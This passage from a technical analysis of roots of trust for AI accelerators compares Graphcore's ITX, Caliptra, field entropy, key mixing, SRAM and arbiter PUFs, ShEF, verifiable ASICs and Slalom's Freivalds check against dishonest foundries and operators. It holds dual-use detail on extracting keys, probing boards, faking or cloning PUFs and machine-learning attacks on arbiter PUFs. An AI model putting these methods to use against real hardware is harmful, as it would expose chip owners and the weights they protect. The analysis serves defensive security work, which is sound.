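The supply-chain part of the team's security analysis has two entries, both about firmware. One covers tampering with the primary bootloader during provisioning, and the other covers components that are not genuine or have known flaws. Neither covers altered circuits. In the threat model, the team trusts the IPU and CCU packages and assumes that attackers can't extract secrets from them or corrupt anything inside. That assumption is hard to reconcile with attackers who control manufacturing, unless they control only what happens to finished chips.

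A modified die would pass all seven steps. If a foundry added a circuit to the CCU that leaked the UDS, or weakened the CCU's random number generator so that the foundry could guess the UDS, the chip would still run Graphcore's genuine firmware. It would therefore have the batch secret and return the right nonce, and Graphcore would certify it.

The prototype also has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without tampering at the factory. The CCU sends keys to the IPU over unprotected wires on the board, through another microcontroller. A technician with a probe could read the keys from those wires, or change the measurement of that microcontroller's firmware on its way to the CCU. The prototype also doesn't encrypt the links between IPUs. An IPU's 900 megabytes of memory holds about 450 million weights at two bytes each. Running a large language model would therefore require streaming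 its weights in over PCIe or spreading them across many IPUs, which would send data to one another in plaintext. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) leaves boards with additional DRAM out of scope.

Vaswani and colleagues recommend moving the root of trust onto the IPU die and encrypting the links between IPUs. That would stop the technician, but it would give TSMC, the IPU's foundry, more power. With a separate CCU, TSMC can tamper with the circuits that handle the weights, but the identity key is in a chip that STMicroelectronics supplies. On a combined die, TSMC would make both those circuits and the hardware that holds the key.

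### Caliptra, an open-source root of trust

ITX was a research project for one company's chip. Caliptra is a root of trust that any chip designer can build into a die. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established it in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). Caliptra's circuit descriptions, firmware and test results are public, which partly answers the complaint that outsiders can't inspect a vendor's security processors. The security firm NCC Group (2023) assessed it for Microsoft. But publishing a design doesn't show that the chip a foundry makes matches it.

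Caliptra doesn't settle who generates the secret. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, revision 2.1, allows three ways to make the UDS seed, the value that goes into the chip's fuses:

- The chip's own random number generator produces it.
- An HSM or other equipment outside the chip produces it, and the factory writes it in.
- The chip combines its own random output with a value that the factory supplies.

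When Caliptra runs as a full subsystem, the vendor can choose between on-die key generation and key injection. A customer who knows only that an accelerator contains Caliptra can't tell whether a factory once had its secret, and would have to ask the vendor which method it used. In the simpler "passive" mode, the surrounding chip follows the rules of version 1, under which the seed comes from outside Caliptra.

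Caliptra stores the seed encrypted, and its hardware decrypts it at each cold boot. Someone who reads the fuses, or who kept a copy of an injected seed, therefore also needs the decryption key. That key is the same for a whole class of chips and is part of the circuit description. The encryption should stop a worker at the programming station, but a foundry that has the layout can presumably recover the key.

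CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes the factory sequence. A chip moves through lifecycle states and can't go back to an earlier one. The tester first checks that the chip works, then programs the tokens that authorize later transitions. Next, it moves the chip to the manufacturing state and burns the UDS seed into fuses. The chip derives its identity key and generates a certificate signing request with an HMAC tag. An HSM checks the tag before signing the certificate, and the tester then moves the chip to the production state.

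The HMAC tag addresses a weakness in the first version of Caliptra. With version 1.0 alone, an attacker between the chip and the CA could submit a request for their own key and receive a genuine certificate. But both sides of an HMAC need the same key, so the HSM has to share some secret with the chip even if it never learns the UDS. The specification does not cover operational security at the factory, including how to keep eavesdroppers away from the secrets, or attacks that open the package.

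It is unclear which accelerators ship with Caliptra in 2026. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" but names no product. AMD, one of Caliptra's founders, published a white paper in 2026 on its MI455X accelerator, which has a root of trust on the chip and can encrypt traffic between GPUs. The paper doesn't specify whether the root of trust is Caliptra or another design. Size is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Caliptra 2.1 has about 1.6 million logic gates, which at four transistors per gate is around 0.002 per cent of the MI455X's 320 billion transistors.

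### Entropy that the chip's owner adds

A chip's factory identity is permanent, so a leaked UDS can't be replaced. Caliptra therefore lets the chip's owner add random data, called field entropy, after delivery. The chip can store 32 bytes of it, in fuses that can each be programmed only once. After the next reset, the chip derives a second identity key from the UDS and the field entropy. The factory identity key signs a certificate for this owner-stage key.

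CHIPS Alliance confirms that attackers who obtained the UDS beforehand cannot derive the new key. Suppose a factory worker copied a chip's UDS in January and a cloud company added field entropy in March. The worker can still compute the factory identity key, but would have to guess the field entropy to get the owner-stage key. If the cloud company accepts only the owner-stage key from then on, the worker cannot use the stolen UDS to impersonate that chip.

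The chip is most vulnerable when the cloud company registers it. The worker can then invent field entropy, derive a false owner-stage key and certify it with the stolen factory identity. The specification therefore requires a registration process that can resist a remote attacker who has the UDS. For example, the company could register each machine over a local cable before connecting it to a network. Afterwards, it should refuse any new owner-stage key for that machine, even one with a valid factory signature, unless it registers the machine again.

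Field entropy doesn't help if somebody reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair. Caliptra has no general service for revoking owner-stage certificates, so CHIPS Alliance suggests owners keep a list of the ones they accept. A second-hand buyer may find all the fuses already used. Field entropy is also optional, and without it the second key offers no more protection than the first.

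For a laboratory that rents its accelerators, the larger difficulty is that the cloud company owns the chips. The laboratory would have to get the list of genuine owner-stage keys from the operator that encryption was supposed to keep out, and an operator with a stolen UDS could add a fake device to that list. Field entropy therefore protects cloud companies from their suppliers, but it protects a tenant only if the tenant trusts the operator's registration records. A laboratory that buys its own chips could register them itself before placing them in somebody else's building.

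### Mixing secrets from several parties

Field entropy is an example of a more general method, in which several parties each contribute a secret and the chip combines them. With contributions from the vendor, the chip and the owner, the calculation would be:

K = KDF(vendor secret ‖ chip secret ‖ owner secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns secret inputs into a key that looks random to anyone who doesn't know all of them. An attacker who has two of the three inputs still has to guess the third. If that input is 16 random bytes, there are 2^128 possibilities, far too many to try, so the attacker has to compromise all three parties to learn K.

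The inputs have to be unpredictable and independent. If a foundry weakens the chip's random number generator so that it produces only 2^32 different values, an ordinary computer can try them all, and K's secrecy then depends on the vendor's and owner's secrets. Using several inputs also doesn't help if one party supplies them all. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, derives an owner key from a key belonging to the chip's creator and an "owner root secret". OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* explains that the creator also provisions the owner root secret when the chip changes hands. If the creator keeps both, the owner has added nothing that the creator doesn't know.

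The way the chip combines the inputs also matters. If it XORed them, the last party to contribute could choose a value that produced any K it wanted, provided it knew the other inputs. With a KDF, that party can only try one value after another and see what K results.

ITX also uses mixing for individual jobs. When several organizations train a model together, each sends the CCU a random value, and the CCU combines them into the key that encrypts saved checkpoints. The key is fresh as long as at least one organization is honest. A later run can recover it only if every organization sends the same value again, so no organization can resume the job without the others.

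The table shows what an attacker would gain under each way of provisioning a chip. In the last column, the relying party accepts only owner-stage keys that it registered securely.

| What the attacker has | Injected secret | On-die UDS | On-die UDS and field entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory's record of secrets | Can impersonate the chip | No secret in the record | No secret in the record |
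| The UDS, copied before delivery | Can impersonate the chip | Can impersonate the chip | Cannot derive the owner-stage key |
| All the chip's secrets, copied after registration | Can impersonate the chip | Can impersonate the chip | Can impersonate the chip |
| Control of the vendor's CA | Can certify a fake | Can certify a fake | Fake is not on the owner's list |
| A circuit in the die that leaks keys | Can impersonate the chip | Can impersonate the chip | Can impersonate the chip |

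Mixing fails in the last row because the die has to compute K to use it. If the die leaks K, the attacker doesn't need the inputs. A compromised die could also ignore the inputs and compute K from its serial number and a key that the foundry knows. The result would look random, and the owner couldn't detect the substitution by recomputing K, because that would require the chip's secret.

With elliptic-curve keys, the owner can check part of this. The chip chooses a private number a and publishes A = aG, where G is a fixed public point on the curve. After seeing A, the owner sends the chip a random number b over a confidential channel. The chip's new private key is a + b, so its public key must be A + bG, which the owner can calculate. A chip that ignored b would present the wrong public key, and a foundry that could predict a still wouldn't know b. Caliptra's key derivation doesn't allow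 such a check. Even with the check, the die would know a + b and could secretly send it to someone else.

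## The case for keys drawn from physical variation

A chip that generates its own secret still has to store it. ITX uses flash memory and Caliptra uses fuses. Both kinds of storage keep their contents when the power is off, so an attacker can open the chip in a laboratory and search for the secret without time pressure. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that makes this storage unnecessary. It derives the same value whenever the chip needs it, using small random differences between transistors that arise during manufacturing.

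Rührmair and van Dijk (2013), in *PUFs in Security Protocols*, criticize many uses of PUFs but also set out the case in favour. A PUF's output is usually harder to read than a key in permanent memory, because it exists only while the chip needs it. Some PUFs depend on irregularities in several layers of the chip, so cutting through those layers changes the output. PUF designers also assume that nobody, including the manufacturer, can reproduce the irregularities exactly.

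If an accelerator drew its key from physical variation, no factory would have to inject a secret, and the fuses would contain no key for an attacker to find. This also seems to help against a dishonest foundry, which produces the variation but can't choose it.

The overview by Rührmair and Holcomb concentrates on two types of PUF, weak and strong. A weak PUF has only one or a few responses, which the chip uses internally to make a key. A strong PUF accepts a huge number of inputs, called challenges, and produces a response to each, so an outsider can test it directly. "Weak" describes how the PUF works, not how secure it is. A device identity key needs only a weak PUF.

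### From memory cells to a key

The usual weak PUF is made of SRAM, the fast memory that chips use for caches and buffers. An SRAM cell contains two inverters that drive each other and settle into one of two states, which stand for 0 and 1. When the power comes on, before the chip has written a value to the cell, tiny differences between the transistors usually decide the state. Most cells settle the same way nearly every time, and the pattern across a few thousand cells differs from chip to chip.

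The pattern is never quite the same twice, however, because temperature, supply voltage and electrical noise tip some cells the other way. A key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the errors. It does this with a fuzzy extractor, which stores some public "helper data" when the chip is first set up. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor for Energy Harvesting* (2025) describes a common version. The chip reads its start-up pattern Y, picks a random codeword C from an error-correcting code, and publishes

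W = Y ⊕ C

where ⊕ means XOR. At a later start the chip reads a slightly different pattern, Y′, and computes

Y′ ⊕ W = C ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y′)

The part in brackets is 1 only where a cell has changed. The chip therefore recovers the codeword with a few errors, which the code's decoder removes. The key can be the data that the codeword encodes.

The simplest code repeats each key bit several times. Suppose five cells start as 10110 and the key bit is 1, so the codeword is 11111. The helper data is the XOR of the two, 01001. At the next start the third cell flips, and the chip reads 10010. XORing this with the helper data gives 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1. Someone who sees only the helper data knows that the cells started as either 01001 or 10110. If every cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, they can't tell which, so the key bit stays secret.

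Repetition alone is rarely enough. Suppose that each cell has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and that the chip repeats each key bit 11 times. The vote fails if six or more of the 11 cells are wrong:

P(bit wrong) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells from 11. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 sounds low, but a 128-bit key needs all 128 votes to succeed:

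P(key wrong) = 1 − (1 − 0.000296)^128 ≈ 0.037

The chip would fail to recover its identity about once in every 27 starts. Designers therefore add an outer code to correct the errors that remain after voting. For example, a standard BCH code stores 131 bits of data in 255 bits and corrects up to 18 errors. With five cells behind each of the 255 bits, nearly 1 per cent of the votes fail, or about two per start. The chance of more than 18 failures in one start is less than one in 100 billion. This needs 1,275 cells, compared with 1,408 for the 11-fold repetition.

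The 2025 sensor design instead selects the most stable cells in advance, so it has to correct only one error at a time, and a simple Hamming code is enough.

The random codeword C is a weak point because anyone who can predict it can compute Y from the public helper data W, as Y = W ⊕ C. If a foundry weakens the random number generator that picks the codeword, the PUF's key is no longer secret, even if the memory cells are perfectly random. Some fuzzy extractors avoid this problem by publishing only parity information about Y, which requires no random codeword.

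### How helper data can leak the key

The secrecy of the five-cell example depended on cells starting as 0 and 1 equally often, but real memory can be biased. *PUF for the Commons* (2023), which builds PUFs for embedded devices, measured a bias of 0.596, so about 60 per cent of cells started as 1.

With that bias, the helper data from the 11-fold repetition gives away information about each key bit. If the key bit is 0, the codeword is all zeros and the helper data is the same as the start-up pattern, which probably has more ones than zeros. If the key bit is 1, the helper data is the pattern with every bit flipped, and probably has more zeros. An attacker who has never touched the chip can count the ones and guess each key bit correctly about 74 per cent of the time. The chance of guessing all 128 bits at the first attempt rises from 1 in 2^128 to about 1 in 2^54.

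*Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) gives a standard worst-case rule for this loss. If a code stores k bits of data in n bits, its helper data reveals at most n − k bits of information. The 1,275-cell arrangement above stores 131 bits, so it may reveal 1,144. Unbiased cells would provide 1,275 bits of unpredictability, so at least 131 would remain secret. With the measured bias, each cell provides only about 0.75 bits, or roughly 950 in total. That is less than the 1,144 bits that may be revealed, so the rule no longer guarantees any secrecy. The true loss may be smaller, but the designer would have to prove it.

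The remedy for this bias is to use more cells and compress the result with a hash. In the 11-fold example, about 300 repeated bits from 3,300 cells would be enough. That many cells would burden a small sensor, but not an accelerator with hundreds of megabytes of on-die memory. *PUF for the Commons* also recommends few repetitions. With three cells per bit instead of 11, the attacker's guesses would be right only 64 per cent of the time.

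Some designs publish new helper data at every use and let a server do the error correction. An attacker who collects many versions can work out which cells are unreliable, which reveals a little more about the key. *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (2018) argues that this extra leakage matters only when the bias is far from 50 per cent, and reports that it was very small for the SRAM chips in its tests.

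An attacker may also be able to change the helper data. The attacker can flip some of its bits, restart the chip and check whether the key still works, learning a little about the secret each time. Some error-correcting codes and decoders are vulnerable to this, according to the 2019 work on key generators. A designer can hash the helper data into the final key, so that any change produces a useless key and the attacker learns nothing from the failure.

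### Enrolment and certification

Enrolment is the first reading of a PUF, when the chip creates its helper data. According to Rührmair and van Dijk, the usual assumption about key storage is that the manufacturer reads the key out of the chip in a secure set-up phase and later uses it to communicate with the device. This is hardly better than key injection, because the manufacturer still ends up with a copy of the key, even though the key originates inside the chip.

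A chip with public-key cryptography can keep the secret to itself. Enrolment would then work like this:

1. The chip reads its start-up pattern, creates the helper data and stores it in fuses or flash memory.
2. It derives a secret from the PUF and an identity key pair from the secret.
3. It sends out the public key in a certificate signing request.
4. The factory permanently disables any test port that could read the raw pattern.
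5. The CA signs a certificate for the public key.

Step 5 brings back a trusted party, the CA. Nobody can predict a PUF's output before the chip is made, so nobody knows in advance which public key to expect. The CA therefore has to be sure that the request came from a genuine chip, and the relying party has to trust the CA.

The CA can get this assurance from a closely guarded production line or from some other secret in the chip. ITX and Caliptra have the same problem. ITX uses a batch secret in the firmware, and Caliptra uses an HMAC tag. A manufacturer that did the same for a PUF would replace one injected secret with another, although the new one would matter only until the CA had signed the certificate.

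### What a PUF adds to a random secret in fuses

A PUF looks much better than key injection, but many of its advantages also apply to a random secret that the die generates and burns into its own fuses. The table compares the PUF secret with the fused secret, assuming the chip never exports either.

| | Random secret in fuses | SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the secret at the factory | None | None |
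| Secret in the chip when the power is off | Yes | No, only helper data |
| Secret in the chip while it is in use | Yes | Yes |
| Source of randomness | Random number generator | Variation between cells, and often a random number generator too |
| Errors at start-up | Rare | Routine, so the chip needs error correction |
| Public data that might leak the secret | None | Helper data |
| Permanent erasure | Possible by programming the remaining fuses | Difficult if somebody has copied the helper data |
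| Need for a CA | Yes | Yes |

The PUF therefore adds protection when the power is off. An attacker who photographs the fuses of a stolen chip finds helper data instead of the key, and still has to work out how the cells would have started. The attacker may have to run the chip and read the cells before the chip erases them, which is likely to be harder than photographing fuses. Tamper-sensitive PUFs would also add some protection against probing, but a designer would have to show that a particular PUF is tamper-sensitive.

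A rented accelerator in a data centre is switched on most of the time, with the weights on the die. A technician who can probe a running chip doesn't need to wait until it is off. A PUF helps most with chips in transit, in storage, under repair or on the second-hand market, where an attacker wants the identity key to impersonate the chip later.

### A physical clone of an SRAM PUF

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) tested the claim that a PUF is unclonable. They examined several ways to learn how an SRAM PUF's cells start up, then modified another chip with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rebuild a chip's circuits. The modified chip gave the same response as the original. They concluded that SRAM is poorly suited to PUFs because it is compact, uses standard wiring and is little affected by changes in its environment. Designers like SRAM for that last property, because a stable PUF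 needs less error correction.

The experiment targeted the team's own proof-of-concept circuit, and an attacker would need expensive equipment and would have to repeat the work for every chip. But an attacker who wants to impersonate an accelerator doesn't need the clone, and so can skip the ion beam. Once the attacker knows the start-up pattern, a program can combine it with the public helper data and calculate the key. The part of the experiment that matters most for accelerators is therefore reading the pattern.

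### Arbiter PUFs and machine learning

Strong PUFs have a different weakness. The best-known electrical design is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a chain of perhaps 64 stages. Each challenge bit determines whether the signals go straight through a stage or swap paths. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. The wires and transistors differ slightly between chips, so the same challenge produces different responses.

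The manufacturer could record thousands of challenges and responses for each chip. Later, the manufacturer could check the chip by sending a recorded challenge and comparing the response with the recorded one, so the chip would need neither a stored key nor any cryptography. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, far too many for an attacker to record.

But an attacker doesn't have to record them all. The delays simply add up along the chain, so a good approximation of the response is

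response = 1 if w₀ + w₁φ₁ + … + w₆₄φ₆₄ > 0, otherwise 0

Each φ is +1 or −1 and is computed from the challenge by a public rule. There are only 65 w values, which depend on the chip's delays. Estimating these values from examples is a standard machine learning problem.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, modeled PUFs with logistic regression and with evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a model and keep the best versions. They broke standard arbiter PUFs of any size and ring-oscillator PUFs, which compare the speeds of oscillating circuits. Up to a certain size and complexity, they also broke several designs meant to be harder to model, including XOR arbiter PUFs, which combine the outputs of several chains. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013), Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues extended the analysis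 to data from real chips. They point out that an attacker can use a successful model to impersonate the PUF, and can copy and distribute the model like any other program.

These results are strong evidence against using an arbiter PUF to identify an accelerator, but they have little bearing on an SRAM PUF that produces a key, because a modelling attack has to learn from challenges and responses. An SRAM PUF's pattern stays inside the chip, and knowing how one cell starts up should reveal almost nothing about the others beyond the general bias. Rührmair and Sölter, in *PUF Modeling Attacks*, accordingly call machine learning the most relevant and effective attack specifically on strong PUFs.

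### PUFs that their maker can simulate

Cloning and modelling both start from an honest PUF. Rührmair and van Dijk consider what happens if the maker supplies something else. Their simplest "bad PUF" replaces the physical variation with a calculation:

r = g_s(c)

Here c is the challenge, r is the response, and g is a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret seed s. The maker knows s, so it can compute every response without the chip. Someone who can only send challenges and read responses has no practical way to distinguish this circuit from a real PUF.

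A dishonest foundry could fake an SRAM PUF by adding a circuit that calculates a start-up pattern from the chip's serial number and a seed the foundry knows, and flips a few bits each time to imitate noise. The chip would create helper data, derive an identity key and get a certificate as usual. The foundry could then recalculate the pattern and combine it with the helper data to obtain the key. The claim that the manufacturer can't choose the secret therefore holds only if the manufacturer builds the PUF honestly.

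Rührmair and van Dijk say that the bad-PUF model seems irrelevant to key storage, because the manufacturer reads the key during set-up anyway and customers must already trust it. They leave the exact relationship between the two to future work. Their reasoning applies to a manufacturer that keeps a copy of the key. But the best argument for PUFs in accelerators is that nobody outside the chip ever sees the key, and that argument fails if someone can simulate the PUF.

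An extra circuit in a PUF would be difficult to detect. Opening a PUF to inspect it destroys it and might still miss the circuit. A trusted authority could publish sample responses from genuine PUFs, but these wouldn't reveal an added circuit that leaves the responses unchanged, such as one that records every challenge. Rührmair and van Dijk argue that if users had to consult the authority each time, it could do the PUF's job itself. They add that a cheap way to verify a PUF's hardware would work equally well for chips with ordinary stored keys, making PUFs unnecessary. This goes slightly too far for accelerators, since an honest chip with a PUF would still leave less for an attacker to find when the power is off than one with stored keys.

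Ostrovsky, Scafuro and colleagues (2013) arrived at the same idea independently in *Universally Composable Secure Computation with (Malicious) Physically Uncloneable Functions*. They studied protocols in which one party makes a PUF and gives it to another that has no reason to trust it. They allowed an attacker to hand over any device that accepts challenges and returns responses. They want each party to rely only on PUFs that it made itself or got from a source it trusts. The owner of the weights has no such choice, because the accelerator's PUF comes on the same die as everything else.

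Ostrovsky and colleagues showed that secure computation is still possible with malicious PUFs if the parties also rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and the PUFs can't communicate with their maker. But Rührmair and van Dijk broke another of their protocols, a commitment scheme designed to work without those cryptographic assumptions. A commitment scheme makes a sender fix a choice before revealing it. In the attack, the sender supplies a PUF that XORs each challenge with a fixed value, and can then open the commitment as either a 0 or a 1.

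In *Universally Composable Commitments with Communicating Malicious Physically Uncloneable Functions*, Abecasis, Mateus and Vlachou (2025) allowed malicious PUFs to exchange a limited amount of information with their maker. They argue that real hardware doesn't rule this out. They found an attack on an earlier commitment scheme and designed a replacement, but could prove it secure only if the malicious PUF has no memory and can receive messages but not send them.

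Accelerators don't use these commitment schemes, so the proofs and attacks don't transfer directly. The restrictions are still relevant, because a circuit hidden in an accelerator has memory nearby and is connected to a data centre's network. A design that is safe only when the circuit can't store or send anything would be hard to rely on in that setting.

Advocates of PUFs can still reasonably reply that a factory that injects keys can copy them without changing the product, whereas a foundry has to alter the circuit to get a PUF's output, which takes more effort and leaves physical evidence. The same is true of a random secret the die generates itself. Mixing in entropy from the chip's owner, as Caliptra allows, would also help against a foundry that can simulate the PUF.

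### ShEF and the PUFs in FPGAs

FPGAs are the clearest example of PUFs in hardware that can serve as an accelerator. To protect their designs, customers often encrypt the bitstream that configures an FPGA. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) explains that Intel and Xilinx FPGAs contain a security processor with access to an AES key, which the device's owner generates elsewhere and loads in a secure location. A PUF can encrypt this key differently on each chip before the owner burns it into fuses, so an attacker who reads the fuses gets only ciphertext.

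In this arrangement the owner creates the key outside the chip, rather than deriving it from the PUF, and may keep a copy. The PUF therefore protects the key from physical attacks but does not remove the need for key injection.

ShEF builds on this hardware to create a TEE for accelerators on rented FPGAs. FPGA makers designed their security features for a single owner who handles the chip before deploying it, and an AES key can't prove a chip's identity to strangers. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the manufacturer provide two keys for each FPGA. One is the AES device key, in fuses or battery-backed memory, with encryption by a PUF as an option. The other is a private identity key, which the manufacturer puts into the security processor's firmware before encrypting that firmware with the AES key. It publishes the matching public key through a CA. An accelerator then starts as follows:

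1. Fixed boot code decrypts the security processor's firmware with the AES key.
2. The firmware hashes a small open-source program called the Security Kernel and signs the hash with the identity key. It uses the signature as the seed for an attestation key, which therefore depends on both the chip and the program.
3. The Security Kernel sends an attestation report to the company that designed the accelerator.
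4. The company checks the report and sends the key to its encrypted bitstream.
5. The Security Kernel decrypts the bitstream and loads it. A set of circuits around the accelerator, the Shield, encrypts and authenticates data that leaves it.

The Security Kernel has no access to the identity key, so a malicious version couldn't leak it. ShEF also treats the host's CPU and the FPGA's external memory as untrusted, including HBM, which NVIDIA's H100 leaves unencrypted. The memory is untrusted because on a cloud FPGA the provider's own circuits handle its traffic and could copy the data.

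Zhao and colleagues assume that the package, the supply chain and the manufacturer are trustworthy. The manufacturer knows both keys at least briefly, whether or not the chip has a PUF. A dishonest employee who kept the AES key could decrypt the firmware, extract the identity key and impersonate the FPGA. A PUF would not prevent this, although it would stop a thief with a microscope.

The data-centre AI accelerators whose key storage is publicly described in the most detail rely on methods other than PUFs. The H100 has its identity key in fuses, and Graphcore's ITX stores a random secret in flash memory. *BOLT* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists fuses, read-only key memory and battery-backed memory as the usual places for root-of-trust keys, in a description that covers both FPGAs and GPUs. A vendor could encrypt its fuses with a PUF without telling anyone. If a vendor does advertise a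 PUF, customers should ask whether it generates the identity key or only encrypts a key that somebody else made.

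## The case for trusting no single die

A malicious die can leak anything it computes with, including a key from a PUF or one that contains entropy from the chip's owner. Some people conclude that the owner of the weights shouldn't rely on a die's own evidence that it can be trusted. The owner can instead check the die's results on other hardware, divide the weights so that no single die holds them all, or limit how much data can leave the building. Other approaches, such as inspecting finished chips or splitting their manufacture between foundries, are meant to make the die itself trustworthy.

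People who take this view distrust different companies. Verifiable-hardware researchers want guarantees that hold even if the foundry is dishonest, and defence agencies worry about foundries abroad. A government that imports accelerators may also distrust the foreign designer, as China's did in 2025.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in its H20 accelerator, which the company was about to resume selling in China after US export restrictions. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted location trackers on exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology in NVIDIA's products, but the reported statement does not identify the experts or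 a mechanism.

In a statement carried by Fortune (2025), NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued against proposals to require such controls. Its main example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip whose key escrow system gave the US government access. Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system. NVIDIA distinguishes hardware controls from optional, user-controlled software, such as a phone-finding feature.

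The denial may be true, but customers can't confirm it by testing. If a trojan responds only to one 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

The debate has since moved from hidden backdoors to open tracking. In December 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that can show which country a customer's chips are in. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a sponsor of the US Chip Security Act, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could meet the bill's location requirements. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this, and its trade association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that NVIDIA announced around the start of December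 2026 that it would require some cloud providers outside the US to use its tracking technology.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains the act. Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The act would reveal where chips are but wouldn't let anyone disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill requiring advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting, which would come closer to what the Chinese regulator feared.

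None of this is evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and the regulator doesn't appear to have published a finding. But a foreign buyer has to consider what the designer's government may require later, even if the designer is honest today.

China has bought few of the chips since. It restricted imports of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security as one possible motive, along with support for Chinese chipmakers and trade bargaining. By November NVIDIA was selling only small amounts of the H200 there, and Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). A Chinese laboratory that bought domestic chips would no longer depend on a foreign designer, but it would depend on a Chinese designer and foundry that it can't easily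 check either.

### Verifiable ASICs

A government that distrusts foreign foundries can try to use a trusted one at home, but only five countries had cutting-edge foundries on their own soil, according to *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016). Building a new one takes years and a great deal of money. Using an old one could reduce performance by a factor of 10^8, counting speed, chip area and energy together.

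They propose using both kinds of foundry. An ASIC is a chip designed for one job, and their system divides that job between two parts:

1. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover. The verifier is a slower processor or ASIC from a trusted source.
2. The verifier sends the prover an input.
3. The prover returns the output with a proof that it ran the computation correctly.
4. The verifier checks the proof and rejects the output if the check fails.

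Using a prover and a verifier only makes sense if together they take fewer resources than running the whole computation on the trusted chip. This condition is hard to meet. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that the trusted technology had to be more than two decades behind the untrusted technology for the scheme to break even. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the original calculation also left out the work of preparing the proofs in advance.

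Like GuardNN's signed hashes, a proof of this kind doesn't show whether the chip also kept a copy of the weights. But verification can make it harder to get the copy out. If each input has only one correct output, and the verifier passes on the output and discards the proof, a trojan can't hide stolen data in the output, because any change would fail the check. It would have to use another channel, such as the timing of its replies or a radio signal. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the verifier would also have to supply the random numbers to ensure that only one output is correct.

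### Slalom and Freivalds' check

General-purpose proofs require a lot of computation because they work for any program. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, and matrix multiplication can be checked with much less computation. Tramèr and Boneh use such a check to let a trusted CPU hand work to an untrusted GPU in the same machine. The trusted part runs in an SGX enclave, a protected program on an Intel CPU. It sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU and does the rest itself, which is about 1.5 per cent of the computation for VGG16, an image-recognition network.

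Suppose the enclave asks for the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, and the GPU returns C. The enclave picks a random vector s and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs)

A correct product AB always passes this check, which takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or 3n² multiplications of numbers. The usual way of computing AB takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million multiplications for the check and 69 billion for computing the product.

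Here is a small example, with the rows of each matrix separated by semicolons:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50)

The GPU returns 51 instead of 50 in the last position. The enclave picks s = (2, 3) and computes Bs = (28, 38), so A(Bs) = (104, 236). The enclave also computes Cs = (104, 239) and rejects the answer because the two results differ. The check would have missed this error only if the second number in s had been 0. If the enclave picks each number at random from 0 to 9, that happens one time in ten.

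The same reasoning gives the general error bound. If C is wrong, C − AB has a row with a nonzero entry, and the check passes only if that row times s equals zero. Once the other numbers in s are fixed, at most one value of the number multiplying the nonzero entry makes the product zero. The chance of missing an error is therefore at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values the enclave chooses from, and k independent checks reduce this bound to 1/|S|^k.

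Slalom chooses each entry of the random vector s from about a million values and checks each layer twice. For a 50-layer network, the chance that a wrong answer from the GPU passes is less than 1 in 22 billion. Because the weights W stay the same between inputs, the enclave can calculate Ws once and store it. Each later check takes only about one multiplication per input and output number. The enclave has to keep s secret, because a GPU with access to s could construct errors that pass.

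### What the accelerator still sees

Slalom can also hide the user's data. The enclave adds a random vector r to the layer's input x, and the GPU returns

(x + r)W = xW + rW

The enclave adds a mask r to the input x and sends the sum to the GPU, which multiplies it by the weights W. The enclave then subtracts rW, which it calculated beforehand, to get xW. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime, so x + r looks random to the GPU. With a single weight of 7, an input of 5, a mask of 90 and the prime 101, the GPU receives 95 and returns 95 × 7, which is 59 modulo 101. The enclave subtracts 90 × 7, which is 24 modulo 101, and gets 35, which is 5 × 7. The GPU does this without learning the input, but it has to know the weight.

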